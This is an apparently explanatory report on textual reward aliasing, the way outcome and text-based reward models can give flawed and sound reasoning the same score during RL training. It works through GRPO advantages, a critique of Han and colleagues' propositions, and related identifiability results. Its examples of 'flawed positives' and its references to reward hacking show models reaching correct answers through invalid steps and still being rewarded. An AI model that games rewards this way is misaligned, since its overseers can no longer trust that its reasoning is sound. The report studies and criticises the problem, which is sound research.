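# Textual reward aliasing: why reward models that read text can give different reasoning the same score

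## What is textual reward aliasing?

Textual reward aliasing occurs when two of a language model's solutions earn the same score during training even though their reasoning differs considerably in quality. Developers often train models that write out their reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions to a set of questions, a scoring system assigns each solution a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. The scoring system normally receives only text, either the whole solution or just its final answer, so the rewards may not reflect the difference in reasoning. When two solutions earn the same reward, training favours neither over the other.

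A question from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, gives a simple example. Alice picks a set A of positive integers. Bob lists every finite, nonempty set of positive integers whose largest member is in A. His list has 2024 sets. The task is to find the sum of A's members.

A sound solution counts the sets on Bob's list by their largest member. Each a in A is the largest member of 2^(a−1) sets, because each of the a − 1 smaller integers can be either included or left out. These counts must add up to 2024, which can be written as a sum of distinct powers of two in only one way: 1024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. So A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, and its elements sum to 55.

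*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a different solution to the same question, by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The solution subtracts one from each contribution to exclude the empty set, although a set that contains *a* cannot be empty. It then assumes, without argument, that *A* consists of the first *n* positive integers, and tries one value of *n* after another. Neither *n* = 10, which gives a total of 1023, nor *n* = 11, which gives 2047, fits. The solution settles on 10 anyway and adds up the numbers from 1 to 10, which also makes 55. A program that compares final answers with an answer key gives both solutions full marks.

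### How a solution gets its score

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It samples each token from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions to the same question on different attempts. Each complete sampled solution is called a rollout. Ding and colleagues call a rollout a flawed positive if its final answer is correct but at least one of its steps is logically invalid, as in the second solution above.

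An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Where a question has a known answer, a simple rule can supply the reward. Ding and colleagues, for example, extract the answer from the rollout and assign +1 if it matches the key and −1 otherwise. Developers can also train an outcome reward model to predict correctness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of the field, describes rule-based rewards as requiring little computation, easy to interpret and relatively hard to exploit. But an outcome reward gives a solution of perhaps several thousand tokens a single number at its end, with no indication of which steps helped.

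A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a written solution. Training one requires a label for each step. Human annotators can provide these labels but are expensive, and a stronger language model can also provide them by acting as a judge. A cheaper method samples many continuations from a step and labels the step with the share that reach the right answer. This label measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is valid, because a continuation may reach the right answer by an invalid route, as Pan and colleagues point out.

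Outcome rewards and standard process reward models use only text, but much of what a language model computes never appears in its text. Nearly all current language models have a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The final layer's hidden state for the latest token determines the probabilities of the next token.

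Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a set of weights over that token and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and add up to one, and they determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the current token's new vector. An attention map is the table of these weights. For a text of T tokens, it has T rows and T columns, with zeros where the column's token comes later than the row's. Each layer contains several attention "heads" that work in parallel, and each head has its own map.

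Researchers often examine hidden states and attention with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from them, such as whether the answer is correct. If the probe succeeds, a simple classifier can extract that information, but the language model may not use it. An internal reward model similarly computes a score from hidden states or attention maps instead of text. Pan and colleagues describe an early design by Guo and colleagues (2025), which applies a linear transformation to the hidden states of all layers, weights each token by its relevance to correctness, and learns from solutions labeled right or wrong.

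### One group of eight rollouts

How much damage an uninformative reward can do depends on what training does with it. A common training method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. For each question, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, scores them, and computes for each one an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

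advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for Alice's question. Three are sound and correct, two are flawed positives, and three give a wrong answer. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the mean reward is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 1 − 0.25², or 0.968. Each rollout with a correct answer, including the flawed positives, thus has an advantage of 0.75/0.968 = 0.775, and each with a wrong answer has −1.25/0.968 = −1.291.

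| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and correct | 3 | +1 | 0.775 |
| Flawed positive | 2 | +1 | 0.775 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | −1 | −1.291 |

GRPO then updates the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, clipping the change to limit the size of each update. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the mistaken subtraction in the flawed solution receives 0.775, the same as the correct count in the sound one. Flawed rollouts receive 40 per cent of the group's total positive advantage. The update also depends on the length of a rollout and the current probabilities of its tokens, but not on whether its steps are valid.

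If a scorer detected the two flawed positives and gave them −1, the mean would fall to −0.25 and the standard deviation would stay the same. Sound rollouts would then have an advantage of 1.291 and all the others −0.775, so training would discourage the two flawed rollouts that it now reinforces.

In the opposite case, where all eight answers in a group are correct, every reward equals the mean. No rollout has any advantage, so the model learns nothing from the group, no matter how many of the solutions are flawed. Outcome rewards therefore provide no signal about the quality of reasoning on questions the model already answers reliably. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, leaves these all-correct groups out of training.

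The tie between sound and flawed rollouts holds only within a group, for one question. Over many questions, guessing should fail more often than a sound method, and each failure receives a negative advantage. Outcome rewards therefore do exert some pressure towards better reasoning, but that pressure can be weak. In one training run that Ding and colleagues followed, the share of flawed positives stayed near 30 per cent while accuracy rose.

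### Where the name comes from

Han, Shan and colleagues coined "textual reward aliasing" in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026), a preprint from Zhejiang University and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, to motivate their own internal reward model, the attention process reward model. Their introduction also uses "process aliasing" for distinct internal reasoning processes that produce indistinguishable text and so receive identical rewards. The complaint is older than the term. Ding and colleagues objected in 2025 that outcome rewards treat flawed and fully correct rollouts alike, and Pan and colleagues list "faithfulness bias", a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its explanation, among the causes of reward hacking (the exploitation of defects in a reward).

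The word "aliasing" goes back further. *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1990) used "perceptual aliasing" for a situation in which a learning agent's internal representation does not distinguish between different states of the world. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992), whether a robot should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but the robot can see only what is in front of it, so its view is the same either way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives "incomplete perception" and "hidden state" as other names for this problem. "Hidden state" there means the unobserved part of the world, not the vectors inside a language model.

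*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) uses a small task to show what aliasing does to a learner. Seven states lie in a row with a goal at the right-hand end, and the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, so the best policy is always to move right. Whitehead and Ballard then gave the third and sixth states the same internal representation. The learner could store only one value for both, and this value fell between the two true ones, too high for the third state and too low for the sixth, which is nearer the goal. Because the third state's value was inflated, the learner came to turn back towards it from the fourth state instead of going on to the goal. Even when the learner started with the optimal policy, it drifted away from it.

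Rewards from different states can be mixed together in the same way. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) gives an example in which two states both produce the sensor reading "blue", although the actions available in them earn very different rewards. A standard learning method wrongly pools the rewards of the two states. An evolutionary algorithm does better because it scores whole policies by their total reward, and so favours policies that avoid the bad blue state, even though the agent still cannot tell the two blue states apart. Outcome rewards exert the same indirect pressure across many questions.

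*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies the same idea to models that predict what a phone's screen will show after a given action. Its test consists of 800 "strict pairs". The two cases in each pair have the same current screen and next action, but they lead to different results because something invisible, such as the content of the clipboard, differs. A predictor that receives only the screen and the action must make the same prediction for both cases, so at least one prediction will be wrong, even if the predictor is larger or better trained.

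Perceptual aliasing is a helpful but imperfect analogy for textual reward aliasing. In perceptual aliasing, the agent lacks information it needs in order to act, whereas in textual reward aliasing the scorer lacks information and the model in training has full use of its own hidden states. Checking for harm also works differently. In a strict pair, the invisible difference shows up on the next screen. When two reasoning processes produce the same text, a reader can't tell from that text which was better, and the difference can matter only through what the model does on other questions.

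### Three cases under one name

Han and colleagues use the term rather broadly. In the introduction they refer to indistinguishable texts, but in the conclusion they refer to "identical or similar" ones, and a sufficiently careful reader could tell similar texts apart. This report therefore separates three cases, a division that Han and colleagues do not make.

*The score is too coarse.* The two solutions to Alice's question are visibly different, and anyone who checks the count of sets will find the mistake. An outcome reward gives them the same score because it considers only the final answer. A reward that also covers the steps could distinguish them.

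*The reward model misses a flaw.* Here the reward model processes the whole text but fails to detect a mistake in it. Ding and colleagues print a solution by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that could test for this. The problem asks for a number k. The solution counts the term 12k twice, arrives at k³ − 6k² + 24k − 35 = 0, tries k = 5 and gets 60 instead of 0. Llama writes that this indicates an error, but still gives 5 as its final answer. The answer is correct because 5 solves the equation without the extra 12k. A process reward model that scored this solution as highly as a sound one would be missing an error visible in the text. Pan and colleagues describe one way this can happen: some process reward models learn to classify each step in isolation, and may give high scores to later steps that build on an earlier error.

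Strict aliasing is the narrow case in which the scored text is identical and only the process that produced it differs. Suppose a model writes the same sound solution to Alice's question twice, word for word, once by working out the powers of two and once by retrieving a solution memorised from the training data. A reward that is a function of the question and the text must give both copies the same score, because its inputs are the same. (A judge that samples its verdicts might score them differently, but the difference would be noise.) Reading the text more carefully can't help. Only a reward with some further input, such as hidden states or attention maps, could tell the two apart. This follows from logic alone, but whether a language model ever produces such a pair, and whether the difference would be worth rewarding, depend on facts about the world.

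Evidence for one of these cases is not evidence for another. When a judge finds flawed positives by reading rollouts, each one it correctly identifies has a flaw visible in the text, so even a very high count is not evidence for or against strict aliasing. A proof that different internal processes can produce the same text does not show how often this happens in training or how often reward models miss visible mistakes. If an internal reward model outperforms an outcome reward, it may only be detecting flaws that a good reader of the text would also catch. Testing whether internal states add anything requires comparing the model with a strong text-based reward model on the same rollouts.

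## Does the proof show that different reasoning can produce the same text?

Strict aliasing requires two different reasoning processes to produce the same text. Han and colleagues offer a short theorem, Proposition 1, as evidence that this can happen. The theorem is correct, but it shows only that a model's attention weights can differ without changing anything the model computes from them. This is a much weaker result than showing that sound and unsound reasoning can produce the same text.

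### The proposition and its proof

An attention head computes a value vector from each token's hidden state. The head's output for a token is an average of the value vectors, weighted by that token's row of the attention map. For a text of T tokens, let A be the attention map and V the matrix whose rows are the value vectors. The product AV contains the head's output for every token.

Proposition 1 concerns the matrix [V, 1], which is V with an extra column of ones. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. According to the proposition, if the rank of [V, 1] is less than T, there is a different attention map A′ for which A′V = AV. Han and colleagues infer from this that textual reward aliasing can occur.

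A′ must also be a valid attention map, so each row must still sum to one, with zeros for later tokens and positive weights for the rest. The proof constructs such a map in four steps.

1. Since [V, 1] has T rows but a rank below T, its rows are linearly dependent. There is therefore a list u of T numbers, not all zero, with two properties: the numbers add up to zero, and the value vectors weighted by them also add up to zero.
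2. Add εu to the last row of A, where ε is a small number other than zero. The last token can attend to every token in the text, so this row has no entries that must remain zero.
3. Keep the size of ε below the smallest ratio of a weight in the row to the size of the matching number in u. Every weight then stays positive.
4. The new row still adds up to one, because u adds up to zero. The head's output stays the same, because the value vectors weighted by u cancel out.

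For example, suppose a text has three tokens and each value vector is a single number, with V = (1, 2, 3). If the last row of the attention map is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the head's output for the last token is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.0. The list u = (1, −2, 1) has both of the required properties, since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 0. With ε = 0.1, the new row is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the output is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2, which is again 2.0. The change moves weight from the middle token to the two outer ones in equal amounts, which leaves the output the same because 2 is the average of 1 and 3. Any ε between −0.2 and 0.2 would work, so there are infinitely many alternative rows.

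Longer texts allow many more alternatives. If each value vector has d entries, [V, 1] has d + 1 columns, so its rank is at most d + 1. The condition therefore holds for every text of more than d + 1 tokens, and the last row can change in at least T − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. The same construction works for any earlier row that covers more than d + 1 tokens.

*ArchSpace* (2026), a work on recording research into model architectures, lists configurations of a current design, Qwen3.5, whose full-attention heads have dimension d = 256. Only every fourth layer in that design uses full attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, to which the proposition does not directly apply. For this value of d, the minimum number of free directions grows as follows.

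| Tokens in the text | Free directions in the last row | Free directions in one head's whole map |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 43 | 946 |
| 800 | 543 | 147,696 |
| 4,096 | 3,839 | 7,370,880 |

The condition is therefore easy to meet in practice. In Han and colleagues' main experiments, the median response was very roughly 800 tokens long, and the limit was 4,096.

### An older result about attention

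Proposition 1 is an instance of a result in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which the preprint does not cite. Brunner, Liu and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They proved that the weights are generally not identifiable once the text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. They also used the extra column of ones to find alternative weights whose rows still add up to one, and shrank the change until no weight was negative. Han and colleagues adapt the argument to language models in which tokens attend only to earlier ones.

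Brunner and colleagues noted an exception for rows that put almost all their weight on one token. If the row in the small example were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), ε would have to stay between −0.01 and 0.005, so no weight could change by more than 0.02. The alternatives would still exist but would hardly differ from the original.

Their proposed remedy was "effective attention", which removes the part of each row that has no effect on the output. That part is the row's projection onto the space of all lists of numbers that, used as weights, make the value vectors cancel out. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute effective attention with a singular value decomposition of V, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent directions. In the small example, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both have the effective attention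 (0.143, 0.286, 0.429), which also gives an output of 2.0. These numbers add up to 0.857 instead of one, and in other cases some may be negative, so they are no longer weights in an average.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant called "efficient attention" that keeps the sum of the weights at one. It turns both rows of the example into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim they cannot. For example, it turns the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into about (0.818, 0.333, −0.152).

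The part of attention that has no effect can be large in a trained model. Brunner and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model in which each value vector has 64 entries. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaked on the token that separates two passages, but effective attention did not. Sun and Marasović found the same difference for the separator token in most of the five language tasks they tried, but not for the special token at the start of the text.

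### Can a head produce the alternative map?

The proof treats any map with positive weights that add up to one as valid, but a real head can't produce every such map. The head computes two more vectors for each token, a query and a key, and scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax function then converts each row of scores into weights. If each query and key has k entries, the table of scores has rank at most k, however long the text is.

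In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the 2019 proof doesn't account for this limit. They trained a small classifier on film reviews. For each review they tested, which had 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps that met the earlier conditions, then calculated the scores that would produce them. All the score tables had full rank, above the head's limit of 64, so the head couldn't have produced any of these alternatives. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the 2019 result suggested, but still considered non-unique weights possible.

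Han and colleagues do not impose this condition on A′ either. The objection is weaker here because their construction changes only one row of the score table, whereas the alternatives in the film-review test changed every row. Changing one row raises the table's rank by at most one, so A′ stays within the limit whenever the original scores have rank below k. If the original scores already have rank k, A′ may exceed it.

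An A′ within the limit could be produced by some set of queries and keys. But a model with fixed weights computes the same queries and keys each time it processes a given text, so each head has only one attention map for that text. A and A′ would have to come from different weights, such as those of one model at two points in training, and both sets of weights would have to give the same value vectors.

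### From attention weights to reasoning

Suppose, however, that both maps do occur. The rest of the model depends on a head's attention weights only through the head's output, AV. If AV is the same, so are the hidden states in every later layer and the probabilities of the next token. Two models that differ only in this way would therefore produce the same texts with the same probabilities.

Such a difference seems unlikely to separate sound reasoning from unsound, since neither (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) nor (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is a better way to arrive at 2.0. The two processes imagined earlier for Alice's question, working out the powers of two and retrieving a memorised solution, should differ much more. They would presumably move different information between tokens, and so produce different head outputs and hidden states in at least some layers. Proposition 1 doesn't cover such a pair, because it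 requires the head's output to stay the same. Its statement and proof also don't refer to the quality of reasoning.

An attention difference that doesn't affect one text may still affect others. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studied a simplified network consisting only of attention layers, with one head per layer and every token attending to all the others. Apart from special cases, if two such networks have different matrices for producing attention scores, they give different outputs for some input, even if they agree on a particular text. If the same is true of full language models, an attention difference that doesn't affect the text for one question might indicate weights that do better on the next. That claim would need separate support, because Proposition 1 gives no reason to think that either attention map comes from the better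 weights.

A simpler argument shows that different internal processes can produce the same text. The text records only which tokens the model sampled. A model that gives a token a probability of 0.9 and a model that gives it 0.6 can both produce that token, although their final hidden states differ. This argument works for texts of any length and covers differences that do affect the computation. Like Proposition 1, it does not show that one process was sounder than the other.

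### A problem for scorers that read attention

Non-identifiability is also a problem for the remedy that Han and colleagues propose. Their attention process reward model takes as input hidden states and raw attention weights averaged over heads and layers. If one head's row changed from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the other heads stayed the same, the hidden states would not change but the averaged map would. The reward model could then give different scores to two computations that are the same in every respect that affects the text, which would be the reverse of textual reward aliasing.

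Part of the reward model's training has a similar structure. Han and colleagues randomly perturb the attention map of a correct solution, leave the hidden states unchanged, and train the reward model to score the original higher. If the perturbed map would have led to the same final hidden states, the perturbation made no difference to the model's output. Otherwise, the model could not have produced that combination of map and hidden states. Either way, the comparison is not between sound and unsound reasoning.

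A large attention weight can also have little effect simply because the value vector it multiplies is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that BERT's heads tend to give the separator token a high weight where its transformed value vector is short (rank correlation −0.69), so the token contributes little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B, a more recent language model, that behaves in much the same way. The marker at the start of the text has the shortest value vector, so the hidden states barely change when the head attends to it.

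The Gemma example also suggests a reason to use raw attention. A high weight on the starting marker contributes little to the output, but it indicates that the head is inactive, which might help to predict whether the solution is sound. A reward model could therefore benefit from weights that don't affect the output. One could test this by training the same reward model on effective attention, or on the heads' outputs, and comparing the results. Effective attention would take more computation, since it requires a separate decomposition of V for every head and every text.

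### What the proposition can still support

Han and colleagues' best reply is that Proposition 1 is meant to show only that more than one internal process can produce the same text, so readers can't always tell from the text which process produced it. They offer a second proposition and a set of experiments for the separate claim that some of the differences lost in the text concern the quality of reasoning.

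This reply is fair, but it means the argument depends almost entirely on the experiments, which do not test strict aliasing. Han and colleagues used another language model, GLM-5.1, to rate the quality of the written solutions, including their coherence and the validity of their steps. They gave GLM-5.1 only the question, the correct answer, the text of the solution and whether the solution's answer was right, so any flaw it correctly identified was visible in the text.

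## Can internal states tell a reward model anything the text does not?

For a language model with fixed weights, the complete text of a question and its solution determines every hidden state and attention map, so in the strict information-theoretic sense, these internal states add no information to the text. They may still help a small reward model, which might detect a flaw more easily from hidden states than from text. Han and colleagues' second proposition doesn't distinguish between these two claims, and their experiment tests neither directly.

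### Proposition 2 and its proof

According to Proposition 2, someone who knows the question and the existing reward signals could predict the quality of the reasoning better, on average, by also learning the internal states. The formal statement is I(Q; Z | X, B) > 0, where Q is the quality of the reasoning, Z is the hidden states and attention maps, X is the question, and B is the signals that existing rewards use, such as whether the answer is correct. I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, and the bar means "given".

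In their proof, Han and colleagues score predictions by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the true outcome. The lowest average loss is the conditional entropy H(Q | X, B) for a predictor that knows X and B, and H(Q | X, B, Z) for one that also knows Z. The difference is I(Q; Z | X, B), which is at least zero because extra knowledge can't make the best predictor worse. This result holds for any variable Z. Han and colleagues add that the difference is above zero exactly when Q and Z remain dependent given X and B, but this only restates the claim. They rely on an experiment for the strict inequality.

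Whether the inequality holds also depends on what B includes. Of the eight rollouts for Alice's question, three have wrong answers and count as unsound. If B is only the correctness of the answer, it identifies those three as unsound. The other five are three sound rollouts and two flawed positives, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.971 bits for each, or 5/8 × 0.971 = 0.607 bits on average over all eight. Hidden states that revealed the flaws would remove this uncertainty, and the proposition would hold. But the flaws are also visible in the text, so if B is the full text, a perfect reader has no uncertainty left for Z to remove.

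Han and colleagues define B as signals computed from the question and the solution. This definition covers both the single bit from an answer check and the entire text, which a process reward model takes as input. The proposition applies to textual rewards in general only if it holds when B is the entire text.

### Text and hidden states determine each other

If a language model's weights are fixed, its internal states can't add information about a solution's quality beyond what the prompt and the solution's text contain. The model computes its hidden states and attention maps from its weights and the tokens so far. Chance enters only when it samples a token, and the text records which token it sampled. Anyone with the weights can therefore run the model on the finished text and get the same internal states, apart from small rounding differences. If X is the prompt, Y is the text of the solution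 and Z is the internal states, then Z is a function of X and Y, and I(Q; Z | X, Y) = 0 however one defines the quality Q. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem that processing an input can't add information about anything else.

The objection is familiar from research on probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that BERT's hidden states can't provide more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence itself does. When they compared BERT with a weaker baseline, the word without its context, their estimates of the information about parts of speech were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages.

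Determinism also rules out the earlier example, in which one model writes the same solution once by calculation and once from memory. With the same weights and prompt, the model performs the same computation both times.

The converse, that different texts produce different hidden states, is less obvious, since many steps inside a language model could in principle map different inputs to the same output. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a developer draws the initial weights from a continuous distribution and trains the model by gradient descent, then with probability one no two texts share the same final-layer hidden state for their last token.

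1. For any two texts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning a very smooth function that a power series describes around every point.
2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting.
3. It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the two texts.
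4. A step of gradient descent doesn't squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training doesn't create collisions either.

The theorem has exceptions, but someone would have to engineer them, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token when it enters the model). The theorem also doesn't cover models with weights rounded to a few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Models with weights rounded to four or eight bits had no collisions either.

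They also recovered text from hidden states, using an algorithm that works from left to right and tries tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds each on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. With more search steps and more candidate tokens, the share rose to 97.5 per cent on a smaller sample. Most of the failures therefore came from the search rather than from a lack of information in the hidden states.

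For a fixed set of weights, the text and the final-layer hidden states contain the same information, including about the quality of the reasoning. Attention maps add no further information. If a reward model does better with hidden states than with text, it must be able to make better use of them.

### When strict aliasing can still occur

Strict aliasing requires the process to differ in a way that the scored text does not record. This can happen if the scorer receives only part of the text, if the weights differ, or if the model takes random reasoning steps that it never writes down.

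An answer check is the simplest scorer that receives only part of the text. It receives only "55" from both solutions to Alice's question. The same problem arises if a reward model receives a finished answer without the thinking, or a solution without a hint that was in the prompt. The hidden states for the answer tokens depend on the earlier text, so an internal reward model might be able to distinguish answers that look the same without that text. But a text-based reward model could too if it received the missing text, which is usually available during training.

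Different weights can produce the same text in different ways. An early checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training) might work out the powers of two, while a later one might write the same solution from memory. Their hidden states would differ, so an internal reward model could in principle tell the two checkpoints apart. But the rollouts in a GRPO group normally come from the same weights. Two identical texts in a group then have identical internal states, so an internal reward model must also give them the same score. Han and colleagues subtract the group's mean from each internal score, which removes any component common to the group. They also retrain their reward model periodically because attention patterns drift as the weights change. Their method therefore mainly corrects for differences between checkpoints, and doesn't reward one checkpoint's process over another's.

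Latent-reasoning models do part of their reasoning in hidden states, so that part never appears in the text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model takes its last hidden state as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with these hidden states, called "continuous thoughts".

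That alone doesn't produce strict aliasing. In the formula that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives for Coconut and a similar model, CODI, each thought is a function of the prompt, the earlier thoughts and the weights. The same prompt therefore always produces the same thoughts, and anyone with the weights can recompute them. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), most current latent-reasoning methods are deterministic in this way. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare, so some researchers add random noise to the thoughts.

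When a model's latent reasoning involves randomness, two rollouts with the same weights can reach the same text through different reasoning. The latent-reasoning model Huginn-3.5B, for example, starts from random noise and refines it in 32 steps by default before it produces text. The noise doesn't appear in the text, so a reader can't reconstruct the steps from the text and the weights.

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's latent steps whether its answer would be correct. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, was nearly 1.0 on school arithmetic and about 0.8 on Python programming, where 0.5 is guessing. But they defined good reasoning as whatever leads to a correct answer, so two different processes that reached the same answer got the same label. The results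 therefore don't show whether the classifier could tell the better of two such processes from the worse.

Even when thoughts are random, a reward can sometimes distinguish them without access to internal states. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds each latent thought fixed, samples several answers from it, and uses their average reward as the thought's score. Suppose one thought leads to a correct answer 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. If we sample one answer from each, the two rewards are equal in 37.5 per cent of cases. The averages approach 0.75 and 0.25 as we sample more answers.

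In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with two thoughts per question. Accuracy was 82.27 per cent with one answer per thought and 84.46 per cent with four. The second setting used four times as many rollouts, but it also beat a setting with the same number of rollouts, four thoughts with two answers each, which scored 82.49 per cent. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint for that setting, so the differences may be partly luck. The method also misses any flaw that doesn't make a correct answer less likely.

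Han and colleagues used ordinary Qwen3 models in their main experiments. These models sample their reasoning as tokens, so none of this applies to them. A reward that takes their full text as input misses no information in the internal states.

### Information that a small reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. In principle, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

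Their alternative starts from a family V of predictors that the reader can use. The input's usable information for V is the amount by which it reduces the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can achieve. If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a more limited family, processing the input can increase the usable information, as decryption does. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, stress that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

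Suppose a solution states twice whether a number is odd or even, and the reasoning is sound exactly when the two statements agree. Each statement is equally likely to be "odd" or "even", independently of the other. A simple reader gives each statement a weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a probability that the reasoning is sound. It can do no better than guess, because neither statement alone is evidence of soundness. If one entry in a hidden state records whether the statements agree, the same reader can predict soundness perfectly. The text and the hidden state each contain one bit of information about soundness, but for this reader the usable information is zero bits in the text and one bit in the hidden state.

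A shortage of labelled examples can have a similar effect. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of how much information a reader can extract after learning from limited data, and processing can also increase this measure. A reward model might therefore need fewer labelled solutions to learn from hidden states than from text.

The determinism objection does not rule out a weaker version of Proposition 2, which says that a reader from V can predict quality better from the text and the internal states together than from the text alone. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended usable information to comparisons of this kind, which measure what a representation adds to a baseline.

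The answer depends on V. The internal reward model of Han and colleagues has only about 46 million parameters (adjustable weights), but its inputs are hidden states from language models with 1.7 or 4 billion. A text-based reward model with 46 million parameters would probably have difficulty reproducing what the larger model had computed. But a text-based reward model built on the same 4-billion-parameter language model computes those hidden states itself. It could in principle apply the small internal reward model to them, so its best version would predict at least as well. The internal reward model might still be easier to train, and it could use less compute because the language model already computes the hidden states when it writes the solution.

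### The residual information test

To support Proposition 2, Han and colleagues tested whether their internal score helps predict a judge's ratings. They sampled six solutions to each of 200 questions from both Qwen3-1.7b-Base and Qwen3-4b-Base, for a total of 1,200 solutions per model. GLM-5.1 rated each solution from 0 to 10 for the overall quality of its reasoning.

They then fitted two linear regressions to the ratings. The first used the answer's correctness, the logarithm of the solution's length, and a separate effect for each question, to account for some questions having higher ratings than others. The second added the internal score. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a regression explains, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the internal score and the ratings after adjusting for the other variables.

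| Model that wrote the solutions | Increase in R² from the internal score | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4b-Base | 0.0171 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-1.7b-Base | 0.0212 | 0.317 |

In a permutation test, randomly shuffled data rarely produced a relationship at least this strong (p = 0.0033).

The increases in R² look small beside the partial correlations because the other variables already explained most of the variation. A squared partial correlation is the increase in R² divided by the share of variation the other variables left unexplained. If both figures come from the same regressions, correctness, length and the question together explained about 85 per cent of the variation for the 4B model and 79 per cent for the 1.7B model. The 200 separate question effects would explain about a sixth of the variation even if the ratings were random. The internal score explained about 11 per cent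 of the remaining variation for the 4B model and 10 per cent for the 1.7B model.

This is reasonable evidence for Proposition 2 if B contains only correctness and length. Han and colleagues trained the internal score to separate correct from incorrect solutions, not on GLM-5.1's ratings, so the training did not build in a relationship with those ratings. R² is also relevant because Xu and colleagues showed that, for a linear predictor with a fixed error variance, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the outcome. However, the regressions assume a straight-line relationship between ratings and log length. If the relationship is curved, the internal score could explain some of the remaining variation just by tracking length.

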